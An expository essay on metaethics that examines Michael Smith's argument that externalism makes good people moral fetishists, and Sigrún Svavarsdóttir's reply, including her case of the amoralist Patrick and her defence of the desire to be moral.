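# Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's reply to Michael Smith's moral fetishism argument

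## Smith's argument that externalism turns good people into fetishists

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the Australian philosopher Michael Smith argued that externalists, who think moral judgments do not motivate by themselves, must hold that good people are motivated by a single abstract desire to do whatever is right. Smith called that desire a fetish. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir replied in "Moral Cognitivism and Motivation" (*Philosophical Review*, 1999). She thought that good people do have something close to this desire and that there is nothing wrong with having it. The dispute belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral judgments are rather than which of them are correct.

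### The terms

Moral cognitivism is the view that moral judgments are beliefs, which can be true or false. If a woman judges that it was wrong to read her sister's diary, on this view she believes something about what she did, much as she might believe that the diary was in the top drawer. Non-cognitivists think that her judgment instead expresses a conative state, which is a state of wanting or caring.

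Motivational internalism is the view that, as a conceptual necessity, whoever makes a moral judgment has some motivation to act on it, though other motivations may outweigh it. Suppose a man says he ought to visit his aunt in hospital but feels no motivation to go. An internalist will conclude that he doesn't really judge that he ought to go and is only repeating what other people think. Without qualification, the view is hard to believe, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) explains, present-day internalists allow that depression or weakness of will can defeat the motivation. They therefore hold a weaker view, conditional internalism, on which moral judgments necessarily motivate people who meet a further condition. Smith's condition is practical rationality. If the nephew is too depressed to care about anything, his judgment may still be genuine. Smith's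 version rules out only a nephew who is practically rational, sincerely thinks he ought to go, and has no motivation to go.

Externalists think this indifferent nephew is possible. Motivational externalism is the view that moral judgments motivate only contingently, when joined to a separate desire or similar state. On this view, a nephew who is motivated by his judgment also wants something, perhaps to do right, to cheer up his aunt, or to stay in her will. Philosophers call the indifferent nephew an amoralist, someone who sincerely makes moral judgments but feels no motivation to act on them.

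The terms *de dicto* and *de re* mark an ambiguity in how we report what people want. Suppose a diner wants what the chef recommends. If her desire is de dicto, she wants whatever the chef recommends, and the recommendation is part of what she wants. If it is de re, she wants the mushroom risotto, which the chef happens to recommend, and she would want it just as much if the chef didn't. Carbonell (2013), in *De Dicto Desires and Morality as Fetish*, takes a moral case from the philosopher James Dreier, in which Kalista desires to do what is right. If her desire is de dicto, she wants to do whatever is right, and rightness itself is part of what she wants. She can want this without knowing which action is right, or while being badly mistaken about it. If her desire is de re, she wants to do something that is in fact right, such as helping a friend, and she wants it as helping a friend rather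 than as doing what is right.

The diner who follows the chef also has a derivative desire. She wants the risotto only because she wants whatever the chef picks, so if the waiter tells her that the chef has switched to the lamb, she will stop wanting the risotto. The diner who likes risotto for its own sake has a non-derivative desire for it and will order it anyway.

### The puzzle behind the book

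Smith (1989) had already used the name "the moral problem" for a clash between three claims, each of which looks plausible by itself. The first is that moral judgments express beliefs about an objective matter of fact. The second is that someone who judges it right to do something has, other things being equal, some motivation to do it. The third, which comes from David Hume, is that motivation requires a desire as well as a belief, and that the two are separate states. But if moral judgments are beliefs, and no belief guarantees a desire, it is hard to see how a moral judgment could bring any motivation with it.

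In *The Refined Moral Problem*, Smith (2023) sorts the traditional positions in metaethics by the claim each rejects. Non-cognitivists such as A. J. Ayer deny that moral judgments are beliefs. John McDowell denies Hume's account of motivation. Externalists such as Philippa Foot deny the connection between moral judgment and motivation.

Smith wants to keep all three claims, and conditional internalism lets him. Star explains in *Smith, Michael*, an encyclopedia entry on Smith's work, why the phrase "other things being equal" is essential. Without it, the three claims contradict each other. Internalism would also imply that nobody can judge an act right but, through weakness of will, have no motivation to do it, and people plainly do. Smith proposes that other things are equal exactly when the person is practically rational. Someone can then believe an act is right without desiring to do it,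 which fits Hume's view that belief and desire are separable, but that person is being irrational.

Smith thinks this is irrational because of what he takes moral beliefs to be about. To believe that an act is right is, roughly, to believe that we would all want it done if we were fully rational. Someone who believes that a fully rational version of herself would want her to keep her promise, but who has no desire to keep it, therefore fails by a standard that she herself accepts. David Brink objected that once internalism is weakened to its conditional form, no inconsistency remains to be solved, which Smith disputes. Thirty years after the book, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) still regards the puzzle as the central one in metaethics and looks to the same family of solutions, though he now thinks that the book's own route to its underlying theory of value "leads to a dead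 end".

None of this gives an externalist much reason to change her view. Foot's solution preserves both the claim that moral judgments are beliefs and Hume's account of motivation, and it seems to require accepting only that amoralists are possible. With the fetishism argument, Smith tries to show that externalism has a much worse consequence.

### The argument

It runs as follows.

1. When a good and strong-willed person changes her mind about what is right, her motivation reliably changes to match.
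2. An internalist can explain this by the nature of moral judgment: in a rational person a new judgment brings a new motivation with it.
3. An externalist must explain it by something outside the judgment, namely the content of the motives that good people have.
4. The only motive that would reliably produce the shift is a de dicto desire to do right.
5. If that desire does the work, every more concrete moral concern the good person has is derivative. She cares about honesty, or about her children, only because she believes that this is right.
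6. Good people care about such things non-derivatively.
7. So externalism implies a false picture of good people, and we should reject it.

Smith's own example is a voter. In Zhang's (2021) version, in *Why de dicto desires are fetishistic*, she has judged that she should vote for the libertarians, and she wants to. Then she loses an argument with a friend, and now thinks that voting for the libertarians is wrong and that she should vote for the social democrats. If she is good and strong-willed, we expect her to now want to vote for them. What happened in her mind to change what she wants?

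On the internalist's account, the voter came to believe that it is right to vote for the social democrats, and because she is rational, that belief brought with it a desire to vote for them. The new desire is de re and non-derivative. She wants to vote that way because of whatever makes it right, such as the help it will bring to poor families, and she needed no further desire to acquire this one.

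The externalist has to explain the voter's new motivation by a desire she already had. It can't be her old de re desire, because that was a desire to vote for the libertarians. As Lillehammer (1997) explains in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, externalists hold that a change of judgment doesn't automatically change motivation, so she might just as well have gone on wanting to vote for the libertarians while thinking it wrong. A de dicto desire to do right would explain the change, because she wanted all along to do whatever is right and has only changed her mind about which party that means voting for, like the diner who hears that the chef now favors the lamb.

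What explains the voter's switch depends on how her friend persuaded her. Suppose she always wanted poor families to live better, and the friend merely showed her that the social democrats will do more for them. Then an externalist can explain the switch by her old concern for poor families, without appealing to a desire about rightness. But if the friend changed her basic values, so that she now thinks equality matters more than the freedom from the state she used to prize above everything, her old desires would still lead her to vote for the old party, so they can't explain her switch. Strandberg (2007), in *Externalism and the Content of Moral Motivation*, finds it not entirely clear why Smith thinks externalists must appeal to the de dicto desire, but suggests that cases like this may be the reason.

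Lillehammer also makes the wording more precise in two places. A desire to do *some* right action would not be enough, since the voter could satisfy it by returning a library book and then vote as she pleased. She has to want, for every action, to do it if it is right. And when Smith credits good people with a de re desire to do right, he must mean a desire to do the things they *believe* are right. Otherwise a voter whose political views were wrong either before or after the argument could not count as good at both times.

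Smith makes the charge of fetishism in a passage that Carbonell quotes at length. Smith lists several things that good people care about for their own sake, including honesty, justice, equality and "the weal and woe of their children and friends". He calls caring only about doing what one believes to be right "a fetish or moral vice, not the one and only moral virtue". Bosco (2025), in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, finds two complaints here. The first is about accuracy, since people who change their minds on a moral question would not describe their motives in this way. The second is about character, which Bosco illustrates with Mother Teresa. It would be odd to say that she had no direct motivation to help the poor and helped them only because she wanted to do what was morally right.

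### One thought too many

Smith supports his complaint about character by appealing to common sense and to an example from Bernard Williams. A man can save only one of two drowning people, and one of them is his wife. A strict believer in impartial morality would have him reason that one of them is his wife and that morality allows a husband to put his own wife first in such an emergency. Williams thought that this gives the man "one thought too many", because the fact that she is his wife should have been enough.

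Smith says the same of the good person as externalists describe her. She cares about her friends, or about honesty, because she thinks that caring about them is right, and this alienates her from the things morality is properly about. Smith argues that a good person cares directly about what she thinks right, just as a good lover cares directly about the person he loves.

The comparison between Smith's fetishist and the husband in Williams's story is loose. Carbonell points out that the husband has two thoughts, direct concern for his wife and a general principle, and the second is supposed to be the problem. Smith's fetishist has no direct concern to begin with. The husband also doesn't change his mind about anything, whereas the fetishism argument is about people who do. Lillehammer complains that we can't learn from a case of settled affection what moves a good person who has just given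 up her most fundamental values. Carbonell even doubts that Williams's verdict holds as a general rule. If the man could reach his wife only by driving his boat through twenty swimming children, he certainly ought to ask whether saving her is permissible. I would keep only the modest point that a husband who feels no urge to jump in until he has consulted a principle does not care enough about his wife. That is a reason to object to a lack of direct concern, but not to having a de dicto desire to do right as well.

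### Miller's objection and Smith's restatement

Alexander Miller objected in the journal *Analysis* in 1996 that the argument begs the question. On Bosco's account of the objection, internalists explain why a good person's motivation changes with her moral judgments by saying that the nature of moral judgment requires it. This only restates internalism, so it explains nothing to someone who doubts the view and gives internalists no explanatory advantage. Miller did not claim that externalists could do any better, and according to Lillehammer he "happily concedes" that they cannot account for the reliable connection between judgment and motivation.

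Smith replied in the same volume of the journal with *The Argument for Internalism* (1996). The restated argument starts from a "striking fact" that is meant to be common ground: when good people judge it right to do something, they are motivated to do it, weakness of will aside. Smith argues that externalists can explain this only by giving good people a desire to do what is right as their "primary source of motivation", from which all the others derive. Smith no longer uses the terms de dicto and de re, and instead contrasts instrumental with non-instrumental desires. The fetishist is now someone whose only non-instrumental moral desire is to do what is right. Lillehammer considers this essentially the same argument, which seems right.

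Lillehammer also thinks Miller's charge fails, and I agree, at least as far as the attack on externalism goes. One need not accept internalism to ask whether externalists have another explanation available and whether the desire to do right is a vice. If Smith is right that they have none and that the desire is a vice, externalism is in trouble even if the internalist's own explanation is thin. Miller's point does more damage to the further claim that internalists have the better explanation. Strandberg, with some hesitation, reads Miller's later textbook as arguing that Smith's own theory also fails to give good people de re motivation, in which case Smith's charge would apply to his own theory.

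Zhang reports that in the 1996 reply Smith explained that "good and strong-willed" people are those who reliably bring their motivation into line with their moral judgments and do not suffer from weakness of will and the like. This definition makes it close to trivial that their motivation follows their judgments, but it creates a different difficulty, because a conscientious fanatic now qualifies as good. Common sense has no settled view that conscientious fanatics care non-derivatively about honesty and the well-being of their fellows. That claim is plausible about people who are good in the ordinary sense, but Smith needs "good" to mean the same thing here as in the claim that good people's motivation follows their judgments.

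An externalist who accepts Smith's starting point can still dispute two of his premises. The first is that only a de dicto desire to do right could lead the voter to switch parties; David Copp, Dreier and Lillehammer all proposed alternatives. The second is that something is wrong with having such a desire. Svavarsdóttir rejected both, but because her own explanation of the switch relies on a desire much like the one Smith condemned, she had to show that a good person could have it.

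## The case of Patrick and the burden of proof

Svavarsdóttir left the fetishism charge to the last part of her article. Before that, she argued against the way many philosophers use internalism to test accounts of moral judgment. They reject any account that can't explain why moral judgments necessarily motivate. In 2001 three philosophers commented on the article in an online symposium, the Brown Electronic Article Review Service. In her reply, Svavarsdóttir (2001) says that her main objective was to undermine this "internalist constraint".

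In a 1937 paper, C. L. Stevenson applied the test to the proposal that "good" means "approved by most people". He answered that a person might know that most people approve of something and feel no pull toward it, whereas someone who recognizes a thing as good must feel some pull. He called this pull the magnetism of goodness, and the proposal fails because majority approval lacks it. The test is also a problem for moral cognitivism, since a belief alone doesn't seem able to guarantee motivation. Wallace (2001) notes in the symposium that non-cognitivists have counted this in favor of their own view. Svavarsdóttir, who has some sympathy for cognitivism, wanted to deny them the use of the test.

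Skorupski (2001) quotes the thesis Svavarsdóttir attacks, which is that, by conceptual necessity, moral judgments come with motivation to pursue what one judges favorably and to shun what one judges unfavorably, "except in individuals suffering from motivational disorders that affect them more generally". The exception covers cases like the nephew who is too depressed to care about anything. A counterexample must therefore be someone whose motivation works normally except where morality is concerned.

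### Virginia and Patrick

Virginia risked her social standing to help a stranger who faced political persecution, because she thought it was right. She later meets Patrick, who could help someone in the same plight, apparently without any danger to himself, but hasn't tried. She first appeals to his compassion, and he answers wearily that he isn't inclined to take on the troubles of people he doesn't know. She then tells him that the injustice is enormous and that he has a moral obligation to help. He readily agrees, but says he can't be bothered. She points out that helping would take little effort and that he would lose almost nothing by it. Patrick replies that this isn't really the issue and that he just doesn't care to get involved in such matters. Afterwards he shows no regret for what he said or for doing nothing.

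One conversation could mislead us about Patrick, so Svavarsdóttir adds some facts about his past, which Bromwich (2013) reprints in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*. Patrick is honest to the point of tactlessness and even cruelty, and he has nothing to gain by misleading Virginia, so he is probably not agreeing with her out of politeness. He is known for his courage, so fear is unlikely to be holding him back. He has often done things that seem plainly wrong, and he showed no shame when his plans went wrong or when he embarrassed himself in public, whereas a weak-willed man who wanted to do better would presumably show some shame occasionally.

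Patrick also does not seem confused about what moral words mean. He seldom uses them and never gives moral reasons for his own actions, but if prodded he will discuss a moral question intelligently and at length, and take a stand on a controversial policy. He usually ends these conversations by volunteering that he long ago stopped aspiring to live by moral standards.

### The argument

Externalists will explain Patrick's conduct by saying that he sincerely judges that he ought to help but has no desire to do what morality requires. Internalists will say either that he doesn't really make this judgment or that his motivation to help is too weak to show. Svavarsdóttir finds the externalist explanation more plausible, but her argument doesn't depend on that. As Wallace and Bromwich set it out, her argument concerns what internalists have to say about the externalist explanation.

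1. The story describes only Patrick's observable behavior, in terms that both sides can accept. It does not stipulate that his judgment is genuine or that he has no motivation at all.
2. Both sides can explain this behavior.
3. Externalists can allow that the internalist's explanation might turn out to be true of Patrick. Internalists can't allow the same of the externalist's explanation. If moral judgment without motivation is conceptually impossible, that explanation is incoherent, and nothing we might learn about Patrick could make it right.
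4. In an empirical inquiry, anyone who excludes an explanation that isn't evidently false or defective has to justify excluding it.
5. The justification internalists have available is that motivation is part of what we mean by a moral judgment. But that is internalism, the very claim in dispute.

The fourth step is ordinary good practice. An inspector who thinks that rust brought down a bridge may rule out overloading once she has checked the traffic records. If she rules it out before checking, because she thinks the idea of a bridge collapsing under too much weight makes no sense, she needs a remarkably good argument.

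Svavarsdóttir allows that internalists could meet the burden by working out the best account of moral concepts and showing that internalism follows from it. But they would have to choose that account without relying on internalism. So her argument, if it succeeds, shows that internalists may not assume internalism at the outset, not that it is false.

Bromwich thinks the outcome depends on the choice of example. She imagines a twin sister for Patrick, Patricia, who hadn't heard about these strangers, agrees with Virginia that she is obliged to help them, and does so. According to Bromwich, the externalist is now the one who excludes an explanation, because an externalist cannot accept that Patricia's sincere judgment necessarily motivated her. An internalist can accept either that the judgment moved her or that a separate desire to be moral did.

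The twins' cases are less alike than they look. Svavarsdóttir can admit that Patricia's judgment might have moved her without any further desire. She thinks people don't work that way, but she offers this as a working hypothesis about psychology and doesn't call the alternative incoherent. She rejects the word "necessarily", which extends the claim to every possible person who judges as Patricia does and adds nothing to the explanation of why Patricia helped.

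### Why internalism seems obvious

Svavarsdóttir needed to explain why many philosophers have found internalism obvious. According to Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues (2011), in *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism*, her main suggestion is that we expect people who bother to make moral judgments to have some commitment to morality. If a colleague remarks over lunch that eating meat is wrong and then happily finishes her steak, we wonder why she brought it up. We should stop being puzzled once we have another explanation for the judgment. In Patrick's case we have one, since he gave his opinion only because Virginia confronted him.

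She also suggests that our own moral commitments, an optimism about other people, and a wish to close off the question "why be moral?" make it hard to imagine someone like Patrick. She presents these explanations as speculative, but they still matter to the argument. If internalism could seem obvious for any of these reasons, an internalist can't offer its seeming obviousness as the missing justification.

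Internalists also have a standard reply to cases like Patrick's, from R. M. Hare. Hare thought that when an amoralist says "I ought to help", he uses "ought" in an "inverted commas" sense, meaning roughly that other people call helping obligatory. He makes no moral judgment of his own, so his indifference is compatible with internalism. According to Wallace, Svavarsdóttir answers that this isn't the most natural way to understand a moral cynic, and that we should accept it only if someone shows, on independent grounds, that nobody can acknowledge a moral requirement without being motivated by it.

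The background facts about Patrick help Svavarsdóttir. When he takes his own stand on a controversial policy, there is no settled conventional opinion for him to report. Hare could reply that Patrick is working out what conventional morality implies, much as an atheist can work out what canon law implies about a new case. But Patrick is blunt, so he would probably say so if that were all he was doing.

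Smith thinks amoralists "try to make moral judgements but fail" because they haven't mastered moral concepts. Bromwich supports a similar view with an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge. A man she calls Albert can pick out sofas as reliably as anyone, but is convinced they are works of art or religious artifacts and that most would collapse if people sat on them. Albert applies the word correctly but doesn't understand what a sofa is. Patrick might likewise apply "obligatory" correctly without understanding it.

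He might, but Albert's odd remarks about sofas show that something is wrong, while Patrick says nothing odd about obligation. Bromwich acknowledges this difference but replies that internalists can draw on a further theory, such as non-cognitivism, to explain why indifference alone shows a failure to make a moral judgment. That answers the charge of circularity, but it requires the concession Svavarsdóttir wanted from internalists. If internalism rests on non-cognitivism, it can't also be a neutral reason for accepting non-cognitivism.

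### Johnson's objections

Johnson (2001) was the commentator least persuaded by the argument. He objected that investigators judge hypotheses by how well they explain patterns, and that a single odd case isn't enough to reopen a rival hypothesis that has already been rejected. If internalism best explains how people's judgments and motives generally go together, internalists may look for a special explanation of Patrick.

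Svavarsdóttir replied that investigators explain single events all the time, such as a mysterious death or a volcanic eruption. She agreed that a good explanation of one event should fit a wider pattern, but objected that internalists refuse to consider the externalist's explanation at all. An internalist who argues as Johnson does has considered it and thinks another explanation is better, which is different from calling it incoherent. Johnson also suggested that when Stevenson required magnetism, he meant only that a theory must explain why moral judgments generally influence what people do. Svavarsdóttir answered that no externalist would deny such an influence, so on that reading the two sides would have had nothing to argue about.

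Johnson then asked what Virginia thinks she is doing when she talks to Patrick about his obligations, since he plainly has no desire to be moral. Johnson expects that any serious person in her place would keep going and describe the cruelty in more and more detail. If moral considerations move only people who already want to be moral, arguing with Patrick is pointless. Johnson concluded that her behavior makes sense only if she takes moral judgments to have motivating power of their own, and that the rest of us think of them the same way.

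Svavarsdóttir doubted that people usually behave like this. She guessed that "a lot of us give up on a lot of" people like Patrick. If Virginia did keep going, an externalist could explain why. Virginia might hope that the details of the persecution would stir some feeling in Patrick and so wear down his cynicism, or she might be reluctant to believe that a man who agrees with her about right and wrong doesn't care about it at all.

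The story also supports Svavarsdóttir. When Virginia first mentions obligation, Patrick has told her only that the plight of strangers doesn't interest him. Many people who feel little for strangers still want to do the right thing, so it makes sense for her to appeal to obligation. Once he agrees that he is obliged to help but says he can't be bothered, she stops talking about morality and starts talking about how little helping would require of him. The idea that she keeps making moral appeals to a man she knows to be indifferent is largely Johnson's addition.

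### What people say about unmotivated believers

Svavarsdóttir's argument requires that the externalist's explanation of Patrick not be evidently defective. Researchers can ask ordinary speakers whether they find it so. In *Is Moral Internalism Supported by Folk Intuitions?*, Strandberg and Björklund gave 176 volunteers, nearly all students, several stories about Anna, who watches a program about a famine and is not at all motivated to give money. In the version closest to Svavarsdóttir's target, Anna is mentally healthy and functions normally. For this version, 139 volunteers (79 percent) answered that she could still think she was morally required to give.

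Buckwalter and Turri, in *In the Thick of Moral Motivation*, suspected that such answers depend on the wording of the question. In one of their four experiments, American adults recruited online read about Michael, who has worked conscientiously and honestly in a sandwich shop for years. After his boss passes him over for promotion several times, he begins to lie about his overtime whenever he is confident he can get away with it. He remembers all the reasons to be honest but no longer has any motivation to be. Buckwalter and Turri asked some readers whether Michael believes that he ought to tell his employer the truth, and others whether he thinks so "at least on some level". Among the 58 readers who passed the comprehension checks, 17 percent of those asked the first question said yes, compared with 76 percent of those asked the second.

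People didn't attribute a moral belief to just anyone when asked the softer question. In a story about a politician who had always served the rich and never supported a measure against poverty, only 6 percent said that on some level he thinks he ought to help the poor. In a later version of the sandwich shop story, Michael also knows of no morally valid reason against being honest. The gap remained, 16 percent to 55 percent.

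Buckwalter and Turri conclude that "belief" has two ordinary senses. A thin belief involves only taking something to be true, while a thick belief also involves something more, such as emotional endorsement or a readiness to act on it. They think that internalists are right about thick belief and externalists about thin belief, so the dispute is merely verbal. They draw this conclusion too quickly, because the two questions differed in more than the verb, and the phrase "at least on some level" by itself sets a lower standard for belief. Moral cognitivists also need only thin belief, so Svavarsdóttir could concede that Patrick has no thick belief that he ought to help without giving up any of her argument.

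Surveys of this kind can't settle whether the connection between judgment and motivation is conceptual. A reader who denies that Michael believes he ought to be honest may just be treating his indifference as good evidence that he has changed his mind, and an externalist can agree that it is. The results also vary between studies. Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2014), in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions*, repeated a study by Shaun Nichols in which 85 percent of 26 students had said that an indifferent psychopath really understands that hurting others is wrong. With the same wording and 93 participants, the figure was 48 percent, and their further studies suggest that most people have a broadly internalist conception of moral belief. Svavarsdóttir needs much less than a majority, though, because a description of someone who thinks he ought to do something but has no motivation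 to do it is not evidently incoherent if many competent speakers accept it.

Björnsson and Francén Olinder share the intuition that people like Patrick lack real moral opinions, and they once took it as evidence for conceptual internalism. In *Internalists Beware*, they imagine that nobody has ever been moved by morality as such, and that we all act on our moral opinions only to appear moral, to ourselves as well as to others. They think this is almost certainly false. But it seems coherent to suspect this of our actual moral opinions, and if it is, genuine moral motivation can't be part of the concept of a moral opinion. So they reach Svavarsdóttir's conclusion about the internalist test while keeping the intuition she tried to explain away.

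### What Smith can say about Patrick

Skorupski and Wallace both accept that Patrick is a counterexample to the internalism Svavarsdóttir defined. Smith doesn't hold that view, and Svavarsdóttir says in her reply that she never ascribed it to him. As a conditional internalist, Smith can grant that Patrick's judgment is genuine and call Patrick practically irrational. On Wallace's account, Patrick might be irrational because he accepts that his obligation counts strongly in favor of helping but still isn't moved to help.

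Svavarsdóttir might answer that Smith also excludes an explanation, namely that Patrick is sincere, rational and unmoved. Nothing in Patrick's behavior looks irrational, but whether it is depends on what practical rationality requires, and we can't learn that by watching him. As Wallace reports it, she objects that conditional internalism raises so many hard questions about rationality that it is of little use as a test for theories of moral judgment. She may well be right, but that doesn't show that Smith's view is false.

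The case of Patrick also does not bear on the fetishism charge, which concerns good people whose motives follow their moral judgments. Virginia fits that description. She helped the stranger because she thought it was right, and if doing right was all she cared about for its own sake, she had the motive that Smith calls a fetish.

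## Svavarsdóttir's defence of the desire to be moral

Svavarsdóttir agrees that people like Virginia have a desire whose content includes morality itself, which she calls the desire to be moral. In the definition that Skorupski quotes, it is a conative attitude toward objects "under a moral mode of presentation". A mode of presentation is a way of thinking of something. A man may think of the ten dollars in his pocket as lunch money or as money he owes his neighbor. If thinking of it as owed makes him want to hand it over, and he isn't just afraid of a quarrel, he has the desire to be moral.

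She returned to the subject in *How Do Moral Judgments Motivate?*, her chapter in Dreier's (2006) *Contemporary Debates in Moral Theory*, where she explains that moral judgments motivate in much the same way as other judgments do. Just as the belief that there is a bakery around the corner moves someone who wants bread, the belief that helping is morally required moves someone who wants to do what is morally required. Most other externalists prefer to appeal to desires without moral concepts in their content, such as benevolence or a wish to be able to justify one's conduct from an impartial standpoint.

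David Copp called this sort of view "crude moral psychology", and Svavarsdóttir accepts the charge. Her account doesn't explain why someone has the desire to be moral, and she doubts that the explanation is the same for everyone. One person may have it because of a religious upbringing, another because of a shameful episode at school. She claims only that the desire plays some part whenever a moral judgment motivates someone who isn't merely trying to appear moral.

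### Why she thinks people have this desire

Svavarsdóttir argues for the desire to be moral from how differently people respond to the same moral judgment. She doesn't use the quicker argument that, if Hume's theory of motivation is right and moral judgments are beliefs, anyone who acts on one must also have a desire. In her 2006 chapter she describes people who almost always do what they think right, even when it requires great sacrifice, and others who hardly ever have the stamina for it. Cynics like Patrick are indifferent, and a few "moral subversives" do things precisely because they are wrong. The same person may also grow cynical over the years or go through a moral awakening. If these people make similar judgments, something else must account for the difference. She thinks the most straightforward hypothesis is a desire that some people lack and others have in varying strengths.

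These differences also tend to occur together. People who act on their moral judgments are more likely to notice moral questions and to react to them emotionally. Similarly, a woman might go to concerts every week, recognize the quartet playing faintly in a shop, and wince at the cheap speakers. We explain all three by saying that she loves music.

Because Svavarsdóttir doesn't rely on Hume, she can put this evidence to philosophers who think that beliefs can motivate by themselves. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, when two people agree that contributing to famine relief is a duty and only one writes a check, such philosophers attribute the difference to some further belief or to a stronger competing motive. That may well be true of someone saving for a holiday, but it is harder to believe of Patrick, who had almost nothing to lose by helping and didn't care.

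### What else a good person cares about

Smith's argument requires that only a de dicto desire to do right could make the voter's motivation follow her judgment from one party to the other. Svavarsdóttir denies this, and Strandberg shows how much of the change in motivation an externalist can explain without that desire. Even a voter who changes her basic values may already have wanted what she now thinks matters most. For example, she may always have cared somewhat about equality but thought that freedom from the state made policies right. Once she decides that equality matters most, she will consider which party does more for it, and her old desire for equality will give her a motive to vote for that party.

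Strandberg concedes that we can't assume a suitable earlier desire in every case. The voter may also still want freedom as much as she ever did. If so, we need to explain why her weaker desire for equality now prevails. The desire to be moral explains this easily, since it now gives her a further motive to favour equality. Svavarsdóttir prefers this explanation.

Svavarsdóttir does object to Smith's description of the desire to be moral as a concern with rightness alone. Bosco quotes her describing a "more general concern with doing what is morally valuable or required", which includes what is just, fair or honest. A woman who returns a lost wallet because keeping it would be dishonest can therefore be acting on the desire to be moral even if she never thinks of the word "right". This makes the good person seem less peculiar, but it does little to explain the voter's motivation. If the voter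 has only now come to think that equality is morally valuable, a wish to be honest and kind won't make her vote for it. She needs the general wish to do whatever is morally valuable or required, which is very close to the desire Smith condemned.

Smith claims that if the desire to be moral explains the voter's switch, good people must care about everything else only derivatively. Svavarsdóttir's better reply, as Bosco reports it, is that externalists need only say this desire is one part of a good person's motivation. A father who adores his children may also want to be a good father. When he realizes that he has been overprotective, that desire explains why he starts letting them walk to school alone. Nobody would conclude that he loves them only because good fathers love their children. Similarly, a good person can care about her friends for their own sake and also want to be moral.

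Svavarsdóttir can therefore accept Smith's remark that good people care non-derivatively about more than "just one thing". She also doesn't have to defend a man who cares about his children only because he thinks he should, because externalism doesn't imply that good people are like him.

### The thought that it is right

Smith also worried that the desire to be moral would alienate good people from those they help, like the husband in Williams's story who has "one thought too many". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Svavarsdóttir answers that good people often respond directly to someone's need for comfort or relief. When a moral judgment comes first, the desire to be moral helps bring about the "psychological transition" from judging that one ought to do something to wanting to do it. It can do so without the person thinking "it's the right thing to do".

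Suppose a nurse at the end of her shift judges that she ought to stay with a frightened patient, and then wants to stay. Her judgment is a moral thought, but she would have had it on Smith's account too. The desire to be moral doesn't add another, and once she sits down by the bed she can give the patient her full attention.

This answers the complaint about what a good person thinks about, but not the complaint about why she wants what she wants, because the nurse may still want to stay only because she wants to be moral. Svavarsdóttir accepts that this can happen and sees no harm in it. According to Bosco, she finds it neither implausible nor undesirable for a good person who has changed her mind to see herself as having adopted a new end because it is morally valuable.

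### The voter on the first evening and a year later

Svavarsdóttir also thinks that a derivative concern often doesn't stay derivative, whereas Smith's picture gains some of its force from assuming that it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she holds that a desire to help someone in need may at first derive from the desire to be moral and later operate independently of it. Similarly, a man may take up running because his doctor told him to and still be running ten years later, though no longer because of the advice. Some concerns even precede the judgments that support them. Bosco mentions a child whose upbringing has made her polite to strangers, and who may care about politeness before she has any opinion on whether morality requires it.

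On this account, when the voter loses the argument, she comes to want to vote for the social democrats because she wants to be moral. Her new concern for equality derives from that desire, so she would drop that concern if her friend later convinced her that equality has no moral importance. She still cares about her children and about honesty for their own sake.

Over the following year she canvasses for the party and meets families who can't afford to heat their homes. She begins to care about how they live. If she now lost all interest in morality and became like Patrick, she would still want those families to be warm.

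Smith could say that the first evening is enough for his argument. On his view, a good person would care about equality non-derivatively from the start, and Svavarsdóttir's voter doesn't. But he also has to show that this makes her worse than actual good people. Good people plausibly care for their own sake about the things they have valued for years, but it is much less plausible that they must already care in this way about something they have valued only since dinner. If she told us that her heart wasn't in it yet but that she meant to vote as she now thought right, most of us would think well of her.

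The same goes for a man who decides that he has treated his estranged brother unjustly and visits him because he owes him an apology. It would be better if he also missed his brother, but if he doesn't, he goes only because he wants to do right. Smith can fairly say that the man's concern for his brother is incomplete, but that doesn't show that his wish to do right is a vice.

Letting derivative concerns become independent creates a difficulty for Svavarsdóttir's account. Once the voter cares about equality for its own sake, that concern no longer depends on her moral judgment. If she later returns to her libertarian views, she will still care about equality, and her desire to be moral will compete with that concern. Smith began from the claim that a good person's motivation reliably changes when her judgment does. On Svavarsdóttir's account, such a person reliably acquires a new motive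 but may keep the old one. This seems realistic, since people who have left a strict church sometimes still feel uneasy about working on Sundays decades later.

### What a moral fetishist would be

Svavarsdóttir also rejects the charge of fetishism itself. She thinks caring whether one is acting rightly is hardly a flaw. In her 2006 chapter, she proposes that the term "moral fetishist" better fits someone who holds himself and others to rigorous moral standards and refuses to consider any question about the nature or basis of those standards. An example would be a grandfather who forbids card games on Sundays and flies into a rage when a grandchild asks why.

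People who want to be moral don't have to be like this grandfather. The voter isn't, since she let a friend argue her out of her political views. If anything, wanting to do what is really right gave her a reason to listen.

Smith could fairly reply that he had a different fault in mind, and that redefining the word doesn't remove it. But Svavarsdóttir's case doesn't depend on the definition. She maintains that Smith has not identified any vice that people with the desire to be moral *must* show. They need not be rigid, nor need they be cold toward their friends, whom they can also love for their own sake. Her claim allows that some will be rigid or cold, especially if the desire is very strong and they care about little else.

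Svavarsdóttir also considers the complaint that tracing moral motivation to a desire debases it. She can't see why doing one's duty because one wants to be moral would be less dignified. If the objection is only that the word "desire" has unfortunate associations in English, she is happy to call it a "pro-attitude towards what is moral" instead.

### Skorupski's driver

Skorupski thinks that moral judgments quite often motivate people by themselves, though they don't necessarily do so, and he sees no reason why a disposition to act on them must rest on a desire. He imagines that he is driving along a motorway, notices that he is low on petrol, and thinks that he should stop at the next station. He sees the turn-off almost immediately. In one version of the story he pulls in, and in the other he drives past, possibly cursing himself for it. Many things could explain the difference, including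 how long he has been driving. We don't have to suppose that he had a desire to do what he had most reason to do in the first version and lacked it in the second. He may have had the same disposition in both, but something went wrong in the second.

Skorupski thinks that Svavarsdóttir moves too quickly from the platitude that other factors affect whether a moral judgment motivates to the substantial claim that it motivates only when joined to a desire to be moral. Hume's theory could help to support this step, but she chooses not to rely on it. Patrick evidently lacks the desire to be moral, but he may also lack a sense of duty, or his cynicism may prevent his moral judgment from having its usual effect.

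Skorupski also describes how a judgment of duty could motivate without this desire. If Patrick has a duty to help and doesn't, he is blameworthy. But it is unreasonable to blame people for doing what they had most reason to do. So if Patrick thinks he has a duty to help, he should conclude that helping is what he has most reason to do, and such conclusions typically motivate people by themselves.

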